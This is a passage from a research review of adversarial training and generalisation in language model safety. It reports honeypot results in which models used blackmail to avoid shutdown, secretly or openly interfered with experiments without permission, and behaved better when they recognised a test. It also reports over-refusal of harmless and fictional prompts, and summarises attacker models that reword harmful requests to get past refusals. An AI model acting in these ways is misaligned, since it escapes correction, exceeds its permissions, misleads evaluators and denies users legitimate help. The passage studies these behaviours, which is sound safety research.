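A small calculation shows why. Let $u$ be a useful feature that the editors leave alone, such as the number of children, and let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. In the original examples, the average of $uy$ is some positive number $m$. Each edited copy has the opposite label and the same $u$, so its average is $-m$. Over both halves of the data the average is

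$$\tfrac{1}{2}m+\tfrac{1}{2}(-m)=0,$$

and in Joshi and He's simple linear model, training gives $u$ no weight at all. They prove that editing too small a share of the useful features can leave the model worse off than no editing.

The same thing happened with real text. After training on 1,400 ordinary examples, a model scored 75% both on statements with replaced words and on statements with inserted words. Training on word replacements instead raised the first score to 80% and lowered the second to 69%. Training on insertions had the opposite effect, with scores of 68% on replacements and 79% on insertions.

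Using more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset when the total number of examples stayed the same. However, the edited data beat ordinary data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also reports no advantage for edited data over a similar amount of ordinary data. A developer who adds pairs with different answers therefore needs to vary what the edits change, because many similar edits may do harm.

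### How long people need to find a failure

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured both the adversary's effort and the model's errors. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they built a system meant to continue a story without injuring any characters. One model suggests the next sentence, and a classifier blocks it if it describes an injury. The system fails when the classifier lets through a sentence that describes an injury.

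Ziegler and colleagues ran three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote failures by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those failures, and they kept only the paraphrases that still got past the classifier, so these were adversarial rephrasings in the strict sense. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Every classifier trained on the same total number of examples, so extra data can't explain the results.

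Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The estimate without the tool is less precise, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5 times as long, but both comparisons indicate a real increase. The earlier classifiers also misclassified the final classifier's failures nearly as often, so most of these failures came from existing weaknesses that training had missed rather than new ones it had caused.

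Although each failure took twice as long to find, one contractor could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day at 26 minutes each, compared with 37 before. The times also depend on who is searching. Members of the research team used different strategies from the contractors and found more blatant failures, with direct descriptions of injury.

The study also doesn't show fewer failures in ordinary use. On randomly drawn story continuations, the original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences and the later ones missed 2 or 3. With so few misses, the true rate for the original could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, so a large improvement could easily have gone undetected. These low rates also depended on a strict threshold that blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. That is tolerable in a story generator, which can suggest another sentence, but would be a serious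 fault in an assistant that has to answer a particular question.

### Programs that search automatically

Programs can search for far longer than contractors. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI and other institutions used a program that adds machine-chosen strings to the end of a text until a classifier mislabels it. The classifiers' tasks included recognising spam. One family of classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round of training, the program attacked the current model and added 200 altered texts to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data.

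After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds took it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

The protection carried over less well when the test attack differed more from the training attack, though larger models seem to cope better with a modest change. Training worked well against a weaker program that searches in a different way. When Howe and colleagues moved the strings from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they put the strings at the start, models of every size lost most of it, but that experiment had only one run. Jia and Liang saw much the same in 2017 when they moved their distracting sentence from the end to the start.

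Howe and colleagues also compared the computation that each side needs. To hold attack success at 2%, the relationship was roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{training}}^{\,s},\qquad s<1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, doubling the computation used for adversarial training would force an attacker to use only 1.4 times as much, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would gain an advantage. Larger models took more computation to attack, and if that trend continued, defence could eventually require less computation than attack. This is an extrapolation from classifiers attacked with strings of characters, and chat models facing fluent rewordings may behave differently. A developer also needs to do the training only once, while an attacker needs computation for each text.

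### Attackers that learn

An attacker can itself be a language model that improves through training. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained one to reword harmful requests without showing it any known disguises. Its reward is a product,

$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}},$$

where the first factor measures how specific and convincing the other model's harmful answer is, and the second measures how well that answer serves the original request. If either is zero, so is the reward. The attacker therefore gains nothing by turning a harmful request into a harmless one, which is the reward's way of dealing with changes in meaning.

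The defender was Llama 3.1 8B. After reinforcement learning on plain requests and successful rewordings, it refused 48% of the rewordings, up from none. Markasserithodi and colleagues then fine-tuned it on its best refusals, some refusals written by another model, and answers to harmless instructions.

The test used five types of attack that were absent from the defender's training. Answers were scored from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a drop of 43%. In a control run that replaced the learned rewordings with examples from one of the five test attacks, the average fell by only 29%. This is good evidence that the source of the rewordings matters, because the control had the advantage of training on one of the tests.

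Protection was uneven. Scores fell by only 20–28% against an attack that adapts to the defender's replies over several turns. The average score for requests translated into less common languages rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on one of the two request sets.

The side effects were large. The defender answered all 100 ordinary instructions in a test drawn from the same source as its harmless training examples. But it answered only 44% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its score on a general conversation benchmark fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

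Markasserithodi and colleagues consider the refusals of fiction acceptable because so many attackers disguise their requests as fiction. These refusals also make the 43% harder to interpret, since a model that refuses most fictional prompts will resist many attacks without getting better at recognising harm. CHASE's harmless examples were ordinary instructions, so adding harmless prompts in the same styles as the attacks, as *WildTeaming at Scale* did, might reduce these refusals.

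These results come from a single cycle of attack and defence. By the third cycle, the average score had fallen by 76%, though each cycle reduced it by less than the one before.

### Can the attacker keep finding new failures?

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both attacker and defender. The paper gives a theoretical guarantee that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender responds safely, as judged by a reward model, to every prompt the attacker could write.

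The guarantee holds only if training reaches the equilibrium and the reward model is right, and a developer can't take either for granted. If the reward model marks a harmful answer as safe, the attacker isn't rewarded for finding it and the defender isn't penalised for giving it.

Training the attacker and defender roles together produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than training an attacker against an unchanging defender, which fits what Wallace and colleagues found with human workers. However, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich, 2026) found that diversity still tended to collapse when training alternated between separate attacker and defender models. The defenders reached competitive safety and remained generally useful.

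They attribute the collapse to GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they used, which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once one style of attack works reliably, training makes it more common, and other styles may disappear before the model has tried them enough to get better at them. An improving defender can make the most common attack less successful, but that may only slow the loss of variety.

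One possible remedy is to reward variety directly, as Yu and colleagues did in the first stage of training their paraphrase writer. The measure of variety then matters, because two attacks can use quite different words and still exploit the same weakness.

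## What AI developers report from training production models

Most of the experiments so far changed the wording of a request or added text to it, but kept the task the same. Companies that release AI models also have to prepare them for new situations, the largest of the three shifts. For example, a model that learned good behaviour in chat conversations may later read a company's email and use software tools with nobody watching.

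In 2025, Anthropic studied this shift with honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In the best-known one, the model manages email for a fictional company. It learns that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it could use blackmail to stay in operation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

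Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give a longer account of Anthropic's attempts to fix this. They think the main cause was that nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training in good behaviour consisted of chat conversations without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, a model reverts to patterns from its first stage of training and continues the prompt like a dramatic story about an AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

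### Training on scenarios like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI system's work. Another model discarded the answers that used the unethical method. The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens.

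The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three honeypot evaluations, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

Next they kept the same kind of scenario but improved the answers, which they sampled with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed this instruction before training, so the model learned to answer that way without it. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the data to 85 million tokens.

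The answers in both datasets avoided the unethical action, but the better ones also explained why it was wrong. In a typical answer sampled without the instruction, the model refused to sabotage a competitor but mostly discussed its goals. With the instruction, it weighed its obligations to be honest and follow the rules. The researchers found much the same result when they cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so differences in the number of examples don't explain it.

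One variant comes close to training on adversarial rephrasings. Kutasov and colleagues wrote an instruction that made the model behave worse, telling it to "stop at nothing" in pursuit of a goal. They placed this instruction before well-behaved answers in the training data and report that this variant reduced misbehaviour more.

Training on honeypot-like scenarios improved behaviour on the honeypots but did not reduce misbehaviour on Anthropic's broader automated assessment, in which one model simulates many kinds of situation for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

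### Training on advice to users

Kutasov and colleagues got a better result from data that looked much less like the test. The data consisted of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and suggests automating small, reversible measures so they happen quickly, while requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

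Claude produced the data in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem related to one section.
3. Draft the prompt.
4. Review and rewrite the prompt, for example to make it sound more like a real person.
5. Answer the prompt with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
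6. Rewrite the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view.

The table compares this data with the honeypot scenarios. The last two rows show what happened when the researchers left out a step.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, filtered answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, better-reasoned answers | 30 million | 3% |
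| Honeypot scenarios, better-reasoned answers | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, all six steps | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, prompts not rewritten | – | 2% |
| Advice to users, answers not rewritten | – | 19% |

The advice data worked as well as the best honeypot data with about 1/28 as many tokens. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on an older version of the broader assessment.

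Without rewritten answers, the advice data barely helped, even though the model had written the original answers under an instruction to follow the constitution. The type of prompt therefore can't explain the result by itself, though it may have contributed. The advice data differed from the honeypot data in both its prompts and the way Claude wrote the answers, so separating the two effects would require rewriting the honeypot answers in the same way.

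Leaving out the prompt-rewriting step made no clear difference, since the gap between 1% and 2% was within the margin of error. The step polished individual prompts, and the data still covered many situations without it, so this result doesn't show that variety is unimportant.

The models finished their first stage of training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have memorised it. But the honeypots weren't fully held out, because Kutasov and colleagues used them to compare many datasets. The result on the broader assessment is therefore better evidence that the training generalised.

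### The same requests in different settings

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's messages the same and varied the text around them. They applied reinforcement learning to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4, using prompts in which a user makes a harmful request. Most of the original prompts had no system prompt or only a short one. The modified prompts listed tools the model could call and had longer, more varied system prompts, some of which tried to justify the harmful request. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present.

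The model's scores on the honeypot evaluations improved faster when the training data included these modified prompts. The paper's introduction says this training "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but in its detailed results the paper describes the effect as small, though statistically significant, which seems the safer description.

Of the experiments developers report in this section, this one comes closest to testing the effect of varied prompts alone, but it changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it can't show which mattered more. If tools never appear in safety training, a model can learn to behave well only in plain chat, much as the Sokoban models learned to ignore a list of names that never changed.

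### Training on documents about AI

Developers can also try to change what a model expects of AI systems before they teach it to hold conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then on a general set of conversations. With a large collection of both documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, a large drop given that neither targeted the honeypots. In a smaller model, the advantage persisted through further reinforcement learning on harmful requests.

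OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports much less success with a similar approach. Midtraining is an extra stage between the first stage of training and fine-tuning. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. It midtrained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose a good action, and another on the same number of documents about AIs that choose a bad one. The third had no midtraining. OpenAI then trained all three to reason about maths, coding and other questions, without any safety training.

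OpenAI tested the models at three distances from the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios.** The model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. The gap was smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly less like the documents.
- **Chat tests.** The models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on five of seven tests. The one trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test, but worse on a test of concern for human wellbeing.
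- **Tests in which the model acts as an agent.** Average scores for the three models did not differ significantly.

The model trained on bad examples is a useful control that Anthropic's document experiments lack. On the chat tests, models trained on either set of documents scored at least as high as a model trained on none. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI safety may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AIs in the text behave. This might also explain some of the improvement from Anthropic's documents.

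### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI had more success when it rewarded good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations around 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier exists. The scoring guide rewards an answer that withdraws the claim and doesn't invent another source.

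They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mix using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests from other projects, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

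The gains also carried over between fields. When all the added conversations were about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%. A model trained without any health or science conversations also did better on health tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that health advice and coding may depend on a shared tendency to be honest, even though they look very different.

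They also ran a control with the same conversations but a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions. The original reward produced significant improvements on seven of ten tests, while the control produced none. As with the rewritten answers in the Anthropic study, the behaviour the model learned mattered much more than the prompts it saw.

The trained model was also harder to steer with hostile instructions. On five health tests, telling it to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its average score by 12 points, compared with 25 for the standard model. Telling it to be a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 9 points, so the trained model had not simply learned to ignore such instructions.

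Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13% to 24% on a set of 20 tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases where neither model refused, and found an average gain of 11 points. But seven of the 20 tests measured the traits used in training, and the average gain on the other 13 works out at about 6 points. On four of those 13, which measured scheming, compliance with OpenAI's rules and two kinds of deception, scores changed by less than 2 points. Refusals may explain much of the improvement on those four tests, but not the overall result.

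### Do these results conflict?

The table compares the four approaches.

| Study | What the model learned from | Training that followed | Results on distant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | Model answers to users with dilemmas | None | Honeypot misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1% |
| Kutasov and colleagues, documents | Text about the constitution and stories about good AIs | General conversations | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
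| OpenAI, documents | Text about AIs making good or bad choices | Reasoning about maths, coding and other questions | No consistent benefit over no documents |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, traits | Rewards for its own answers | None | Better on 44 of 53 tests |

The results for advice and traits are compatible with OpenAI's weak result for documents. With advice and traits, the model learned directly how to answer people, whereas the documents described how other AIs behaved. The choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning probably doesn't explain the difference, because Kutasov and colleagues say that their prompts had similar effects with either method.

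The two document studies are harder to reconcile. They used different kinds of text, and OpenAI followed its documents with extensive training unrelated to safety. The studies also agree more than their summaries suggest, since good examples reduced blackmail in OpenAI's experiment too. If Anthropic had tested its document-trained models on OpenAI's wider range of tests, it might have found similarly mixed results.

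Together, the two studies that trained on answers give good evidence that improving the answers can matter more than adding similar prompts. Both already used prompts from many situations, so they don't show that variety in the prompts is unnecessary.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may do better on honeypots because it has learned to recognise them. This is evaluation awareness, and a small calculation shows how misleading it can be. Let $q$ be the share of test prompts that a model recognises as tests, $m_1$ its rate of misbehaviour on those prompts and $m_0$ its rate on the rest. The measured rate is

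$$q\,m_1+(1-q)\,m_0.$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 24% of the time when it doesn't. If training raises $q$, the share of tests the model recognises, from 10% to 90%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from about 22% to 2%. But in real use, where there is no test to recognise, the model still misbehaves 24% of the time.

These numbers are invented, but the concern is realistic. Anthropic's original honeypot study, *Agentic misalignment*, found that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. Training on honeypot-like prompts could teach a model the signs of a test along with the right action. The advice data should carry less of this risk because its prompts look like ordinary conversations.

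Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-like scenarios, and it is hard to tell how much this made the model less deceptive and how much it taught the model to recognise tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took a deceptive action on only two of about 52,000 honeypot prompts. But in about 13% of transcripts from the broader automated assessment, the model commented on the suspicious setting or refused because of it. Anthropic expects that this is related to the safety training it added on behaviours similar to those in the tests.

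Two outside organisations saw the same trend. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when asked directly, it was about as good as earlier models at telling tests from real use. Training may therefore have made the model consider whether it was being tested more often, without making it better at detecting tests. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found no strategic deception but couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason.

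A model may recognise a test without saying so, so discarding the transcripts in which it mentions one doesn't rule out evaluation awareness. Anthropic therefore examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features and found that, on honeypot-like prompts, the one that grew most during later training was associated with fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed features like this, the model sometimes misbehaved more, mainly by going along with harmful requests. Even in the worst case, it behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better. This is fairly good evidence that evaluation awareness explains only some of the improvement, although suppressing a few features may not remove the awareness completely.

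Claude Haiku 4.5 was also trained on honeypot-like scenarios. According to its system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld the full honeypot results because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic also didn't trust the tests to represent real situations, because they were many similar variants of three core scenarios. This is a practical example of the earlier point that rewording requests can't replace adding new ones. Anthropic later listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as the first in a run of models with a perfect score on the blackmail test, but given the system card's warning, that score is weak evidence of how the model would behave in real use.

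The problem may persist in later models. Anthropic reported low rates of undesirable behaviour for Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to use the newer training methods. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that Anthropic found that model voiced awareness of being evaluated more than Claude Opus 4.7 did, although one automated test showed the opposite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a significant rise in evaluation awareness over earlier models. It also says that the model's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

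Honeypot-like training is probably not the only cause. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues wrote that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had received it. If Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not receive it either, something else must have raised their awareness, perhaps greater ability or other kinds of safety training.

### Tests closer to real use

Prompts from real conversations make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Jagadeesh and colleagues used such prompts in 16 tests, and their model improved on 14 of them. The average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. The smaller gain could mean that evaluation awareness inflated the other results, but the 16 tests also measured different behaviour and may have left less room to improve. At least some of the benefit seems to carry over to real conversations.

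OpenAI did not control for evaluation awareness in its document study, and says that documents about AI safety might increase it. This could have hidden a difference between the models or created one.

Another approach is to write new scenarios after developers have solved the old ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) did this with recent models from several companies. In one scenario, the model runs experiments for an AI laboratory and has objected to one of them on ethical grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with that experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The Claude models never interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.5 openly changed or blocked the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20.

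A perfect score on the blackmail test therefore doesn't mean that a model will follow its instructions in every new situation. The rates are a poor basis for ranking models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and developed this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suspecting a test didn't reliably improve behaviour. Gemini interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs where it suspected a test and in 4 of the other 8.

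### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test a released model, but they usually can't find out which training data caused its behaviour. Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5 on a proprietary mix of public information, private datasets and machine-written data, then fine-tuned the model towards its constitution. Sun and colleagues measured how close test prompts were to public instruction data, but Anthropic's description is too general for outsiders to do the same with Claude Sonnet 5.

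Released models also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one method. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic improved other training data and rewards while introducing the methods they describe. Their controlled experiments give better evidence about causes, but used mainly small and medium-sized Claude models, and Anthropic designed both the training and most of the tests.

Independent teams repeat a developer's training less often than they test its finished models. OpenAI's document study is a partial exception because it used another team's public dataset. It found the same pattern as that team on closely related questions, but with smaller differences, and little effect on more distant tests. The advice and trait results are more encouraging, but each comes from a single company's models, so the same training method may not work as well on another developer's models.

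## Why covering more wordings helps only so far

Training on reworded prompts has helped mainly with prompts like those in training, and less with unfamiliar kinds. Learning theory offers some reasons for this, though its results depend on assumptions that language models meet only roughly.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied programs that learn from one source of data and then work on another, such as a spam filter trained on some people's email and used by someone else. Their main result covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refuse a prompt. Write $S$ for the training prompts, $T$ for the new ones, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the error rates of a model $h$ on each. For every model in a class $\mathcal{H}$,

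$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

Here $d$ is a distance between the two sets of prompts, and $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of errors on $S$ and $T$ that any single model in the class can reach. So a model is sure to do well on new prompts if it does well in training, the new prompts are close to the training ones, and some model in the class could do well on both.

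Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of training prompts and some fraction of new prompts. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models. It is large when two models can behave the same on training prompts but differently on new ones.

Adding the kinds of prompt that people will actually use brings $S$ closer to $T$. Suppose a developer has some examples from $T$ and gives them a share $w$ of the weight in training. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the model's error on $T$ then differs from its weighted average error by at most

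$$(1-w)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda\right).$$

Giving the new prompts half the weight therefore halves the largest possible gap, but the developer must already have examples of those prompts.

Faithful rephrasings usually keep $\lambda$ small, because they don't change the right answer and one model can be right on both sets. $\lambda$ grows when the same prompt needs different answers in different places. Suppose a hospital and a school use the same model, and 10% of prompts in each place are questions about drug doses. The model should answer them in the hospital and refuse them in the school. If the prompt doesn't show where the question comes from, every model gets these questions wrong in one place or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.1. Adding the location to the prompt would help, but more rewordings wouldn't.

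Making two sets of prompts look alike inside the model doesn't solve this problem, and can make it worse. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an image network whose training had made two sources of pictures hard to tell apart. The lowest combined error on both sources achievable from its hidden states was much higher than with an ordinary pretrained network. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also warns that entirely removing the distance between two sets of data may not be enough. Methods that pull the hidden states of paraphrases together carry the same risk, since they might also merge prompts that need different answers.

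For large language models, the bound is more useful for reasoning than for calculating error rates. Estimating the distance from samples adds an error term that depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of prompts that its models could label in every possible way. If that number were a billion, the developer would need about 900 billion prompts from each source just to bring this term down to 1, which is already the highest possible error rate.

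The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because it has to hold for every model in the class, including many that training would never produce. A flexible class contains two models that agree on every English prompt and disagree on every French one, so the distance between the languages is as large as possible and the bound guarantees nothing. Yet refusals trained in English often carry over to other languages.

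### A billion combinations

Suppose the wording of a prompt has 30 features, each either present or absent, such as the past tense, a typo, a fictional setting or a list of tools. If they vary independently, there are $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. A training set of 10,000 examples covers less than 0.001% of them, and even ten million examples would cover less than 1%. Different models could fit the same examples but behave differently on the remaining combinations, so it matters a great deal which model training finds.

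This would be hopeless for a model that had to memorise the right answer to each combination. But a model can also learn about the features one at a time. In 10,000 random examples, each feature is present about 5,000 times and absent about 5,000 times, which is plenty of evidence that, say, a typo doesn't affect the right answer. In the simplest case, each feature adds a fixed amount to a score:

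$$\text{score}=b+\sum_{j=1}^{30}w_jx_j,$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 otherwise. There are only 31 unknown numbers, so 31 suitably varied examples with exact scores are enough to find them all. The model would then be right on all billion combinations.

Real failures can depend on several features at once. The next table shows how many of 10,000 random examples would contain a particular set of features.

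| Features that must occur together | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected examples | 5,000 | 2,500 | 313 | 10 | 0.3 |

Random rewording covers simple failures very well, but it will probably miss a failure that occurs only when a prompt combines 15 particular features. An adversary searching for failures has a better chance of finding one like this, because the search can concentrate on promising combinations.

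More examples don't help at all with a feature that never varies. Training adjusts $w_j$ in proportion to $x_j$. If no training prompt contains a list of tools, $x_j$ is always 0 and $w_j$ keeps its value from before fine-tuning. In a real network, features share parameters, so training may well change how the model responds to tools, but the data don't determine whether that change is an improvement.

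The experiments fit this picture fairly well. Wei and colleagues got most of the benefit on other prompts by the same writers from about ten varied prompts. The Sokoban models ignored a list of move names that had never changed in training. But real wording can't be reduced to 30 independent switches. If two features always occur together in training, the data can't show which of them matters.

### When correct examples raise ordinary error

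In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse on ordinary inputs. They assume error-free labels and a linear model with more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly. They also assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

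They illustrate this with a three-feature model, which we can apply to refusals with an invented example. The model scores requests for harm. The right score is 4 if the request asks for dangerous instructions and 0 otherwise. One feature marks dangerous instructions, another marks a story, and the third covers everything in the ordinary training data. That data contains no dangerous requests or stories, so the weights on the first two features are both 0.

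The developer now adds a single disguised request, which asks for dangerous instructions inside a story and has a correct score of 4. The two weights therefore have to add up to 4. The right weights are 4 for the dangerous request and 0 for the story, but training picks 2 and 2 because the sum of their squares is smaller (8 rather than 16). The model then gives a harmless story the same score as a plain request for dangerous instructions.

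| Training data | Plain dangerous request | Harmless story | Disguised dangerous request | Average squared error in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right score | 4 | 0 | 4 | – |
| Ordinary data only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Plus the disguised request | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Plus a harmless story | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The last column assumes that 1% of ordinary requests are dangerous, 10% are stories and none are both. Adding the disguised request nearly triples the error, because stories are much more common than dangerous requests. Adding one harmless story removes the error. More generally, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra data can't raise ordinary error in this setting if the training examples together cover every direction in which inputs can vary. This may partly explain why harmless look-alikes helped so much in *WildTeaming at Scale*.

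Language models aren't linear, and fine-tuning doesn't usually fit every example exactly, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. But adversarial training has a similar drawback in image recognition. On a standard set of small photographs, it raised accuracy on images altered to fool the model from 0.8% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports the same drop on unaltered images, even though the model classified every training image correctly, altered or not. The network was therefore large enough to learn both kinds of image, and the drop came from how it generalised to new ones.

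The loss of accuracy on unaltered images shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues added training images, and they reduced it further with robust self-training. In this method, an ordinary model first labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second model then learns to give those labels even when the images are altered. With 500,000 extra images, accuracy was 91.8% on unaltered images and 58.5% on altered ones, and the method recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. They prove that in the linear setting the method recovers all of the lost accuracy. Consistency training also uses an ordinary model's answers as targets.

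Some alterations do not reduce ordinary accuracy. Training on rotated and shifted images raised it slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. But Raghunathan and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues in which the trade-off persists even with unlimited data, because the alterations are large enough to change the right answer.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can fail by changing its answer when the meaning stays the same, or by keeping its answer when the meaning changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that training against one of these failures can cause the other. The problem arises when a developer uses the distance between inputs to decide which ones count as "the same".

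John's fruit bill shows how this could happen with text. The "Suppose" version changes many words but not the total, while adding "more" after "oranges at 5 dollars" raises the total from 22 dollars to 28. If a developer trains the model to ignore every edit up to the size of the "Suppose" version, the model will also ignore "more" and answer 22. If the developer allows only smaller edits, the model may still fail on the "Suppose" version.

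A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure is as hard to build as a perfect model. Anyone with a perfect measure could answer a new question by finding the closest solved question and copying its answer.

The researchers tested the trade-off on images of handwritten digits. The developers of one model had proved that it would keep the right label on at least 87% of test images, even if an attacker changed the brightness of every pixel by up to 40% of the full range. One researcher then edited 50 images by hand within this limit, trying to turn each digit into another. The model's labels matched those of human judges on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was correct, but it assumed that such edits never change the digit.

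Models trained to resist much smaller changes were also worse than an undefended model at detecting when the digit had changed. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

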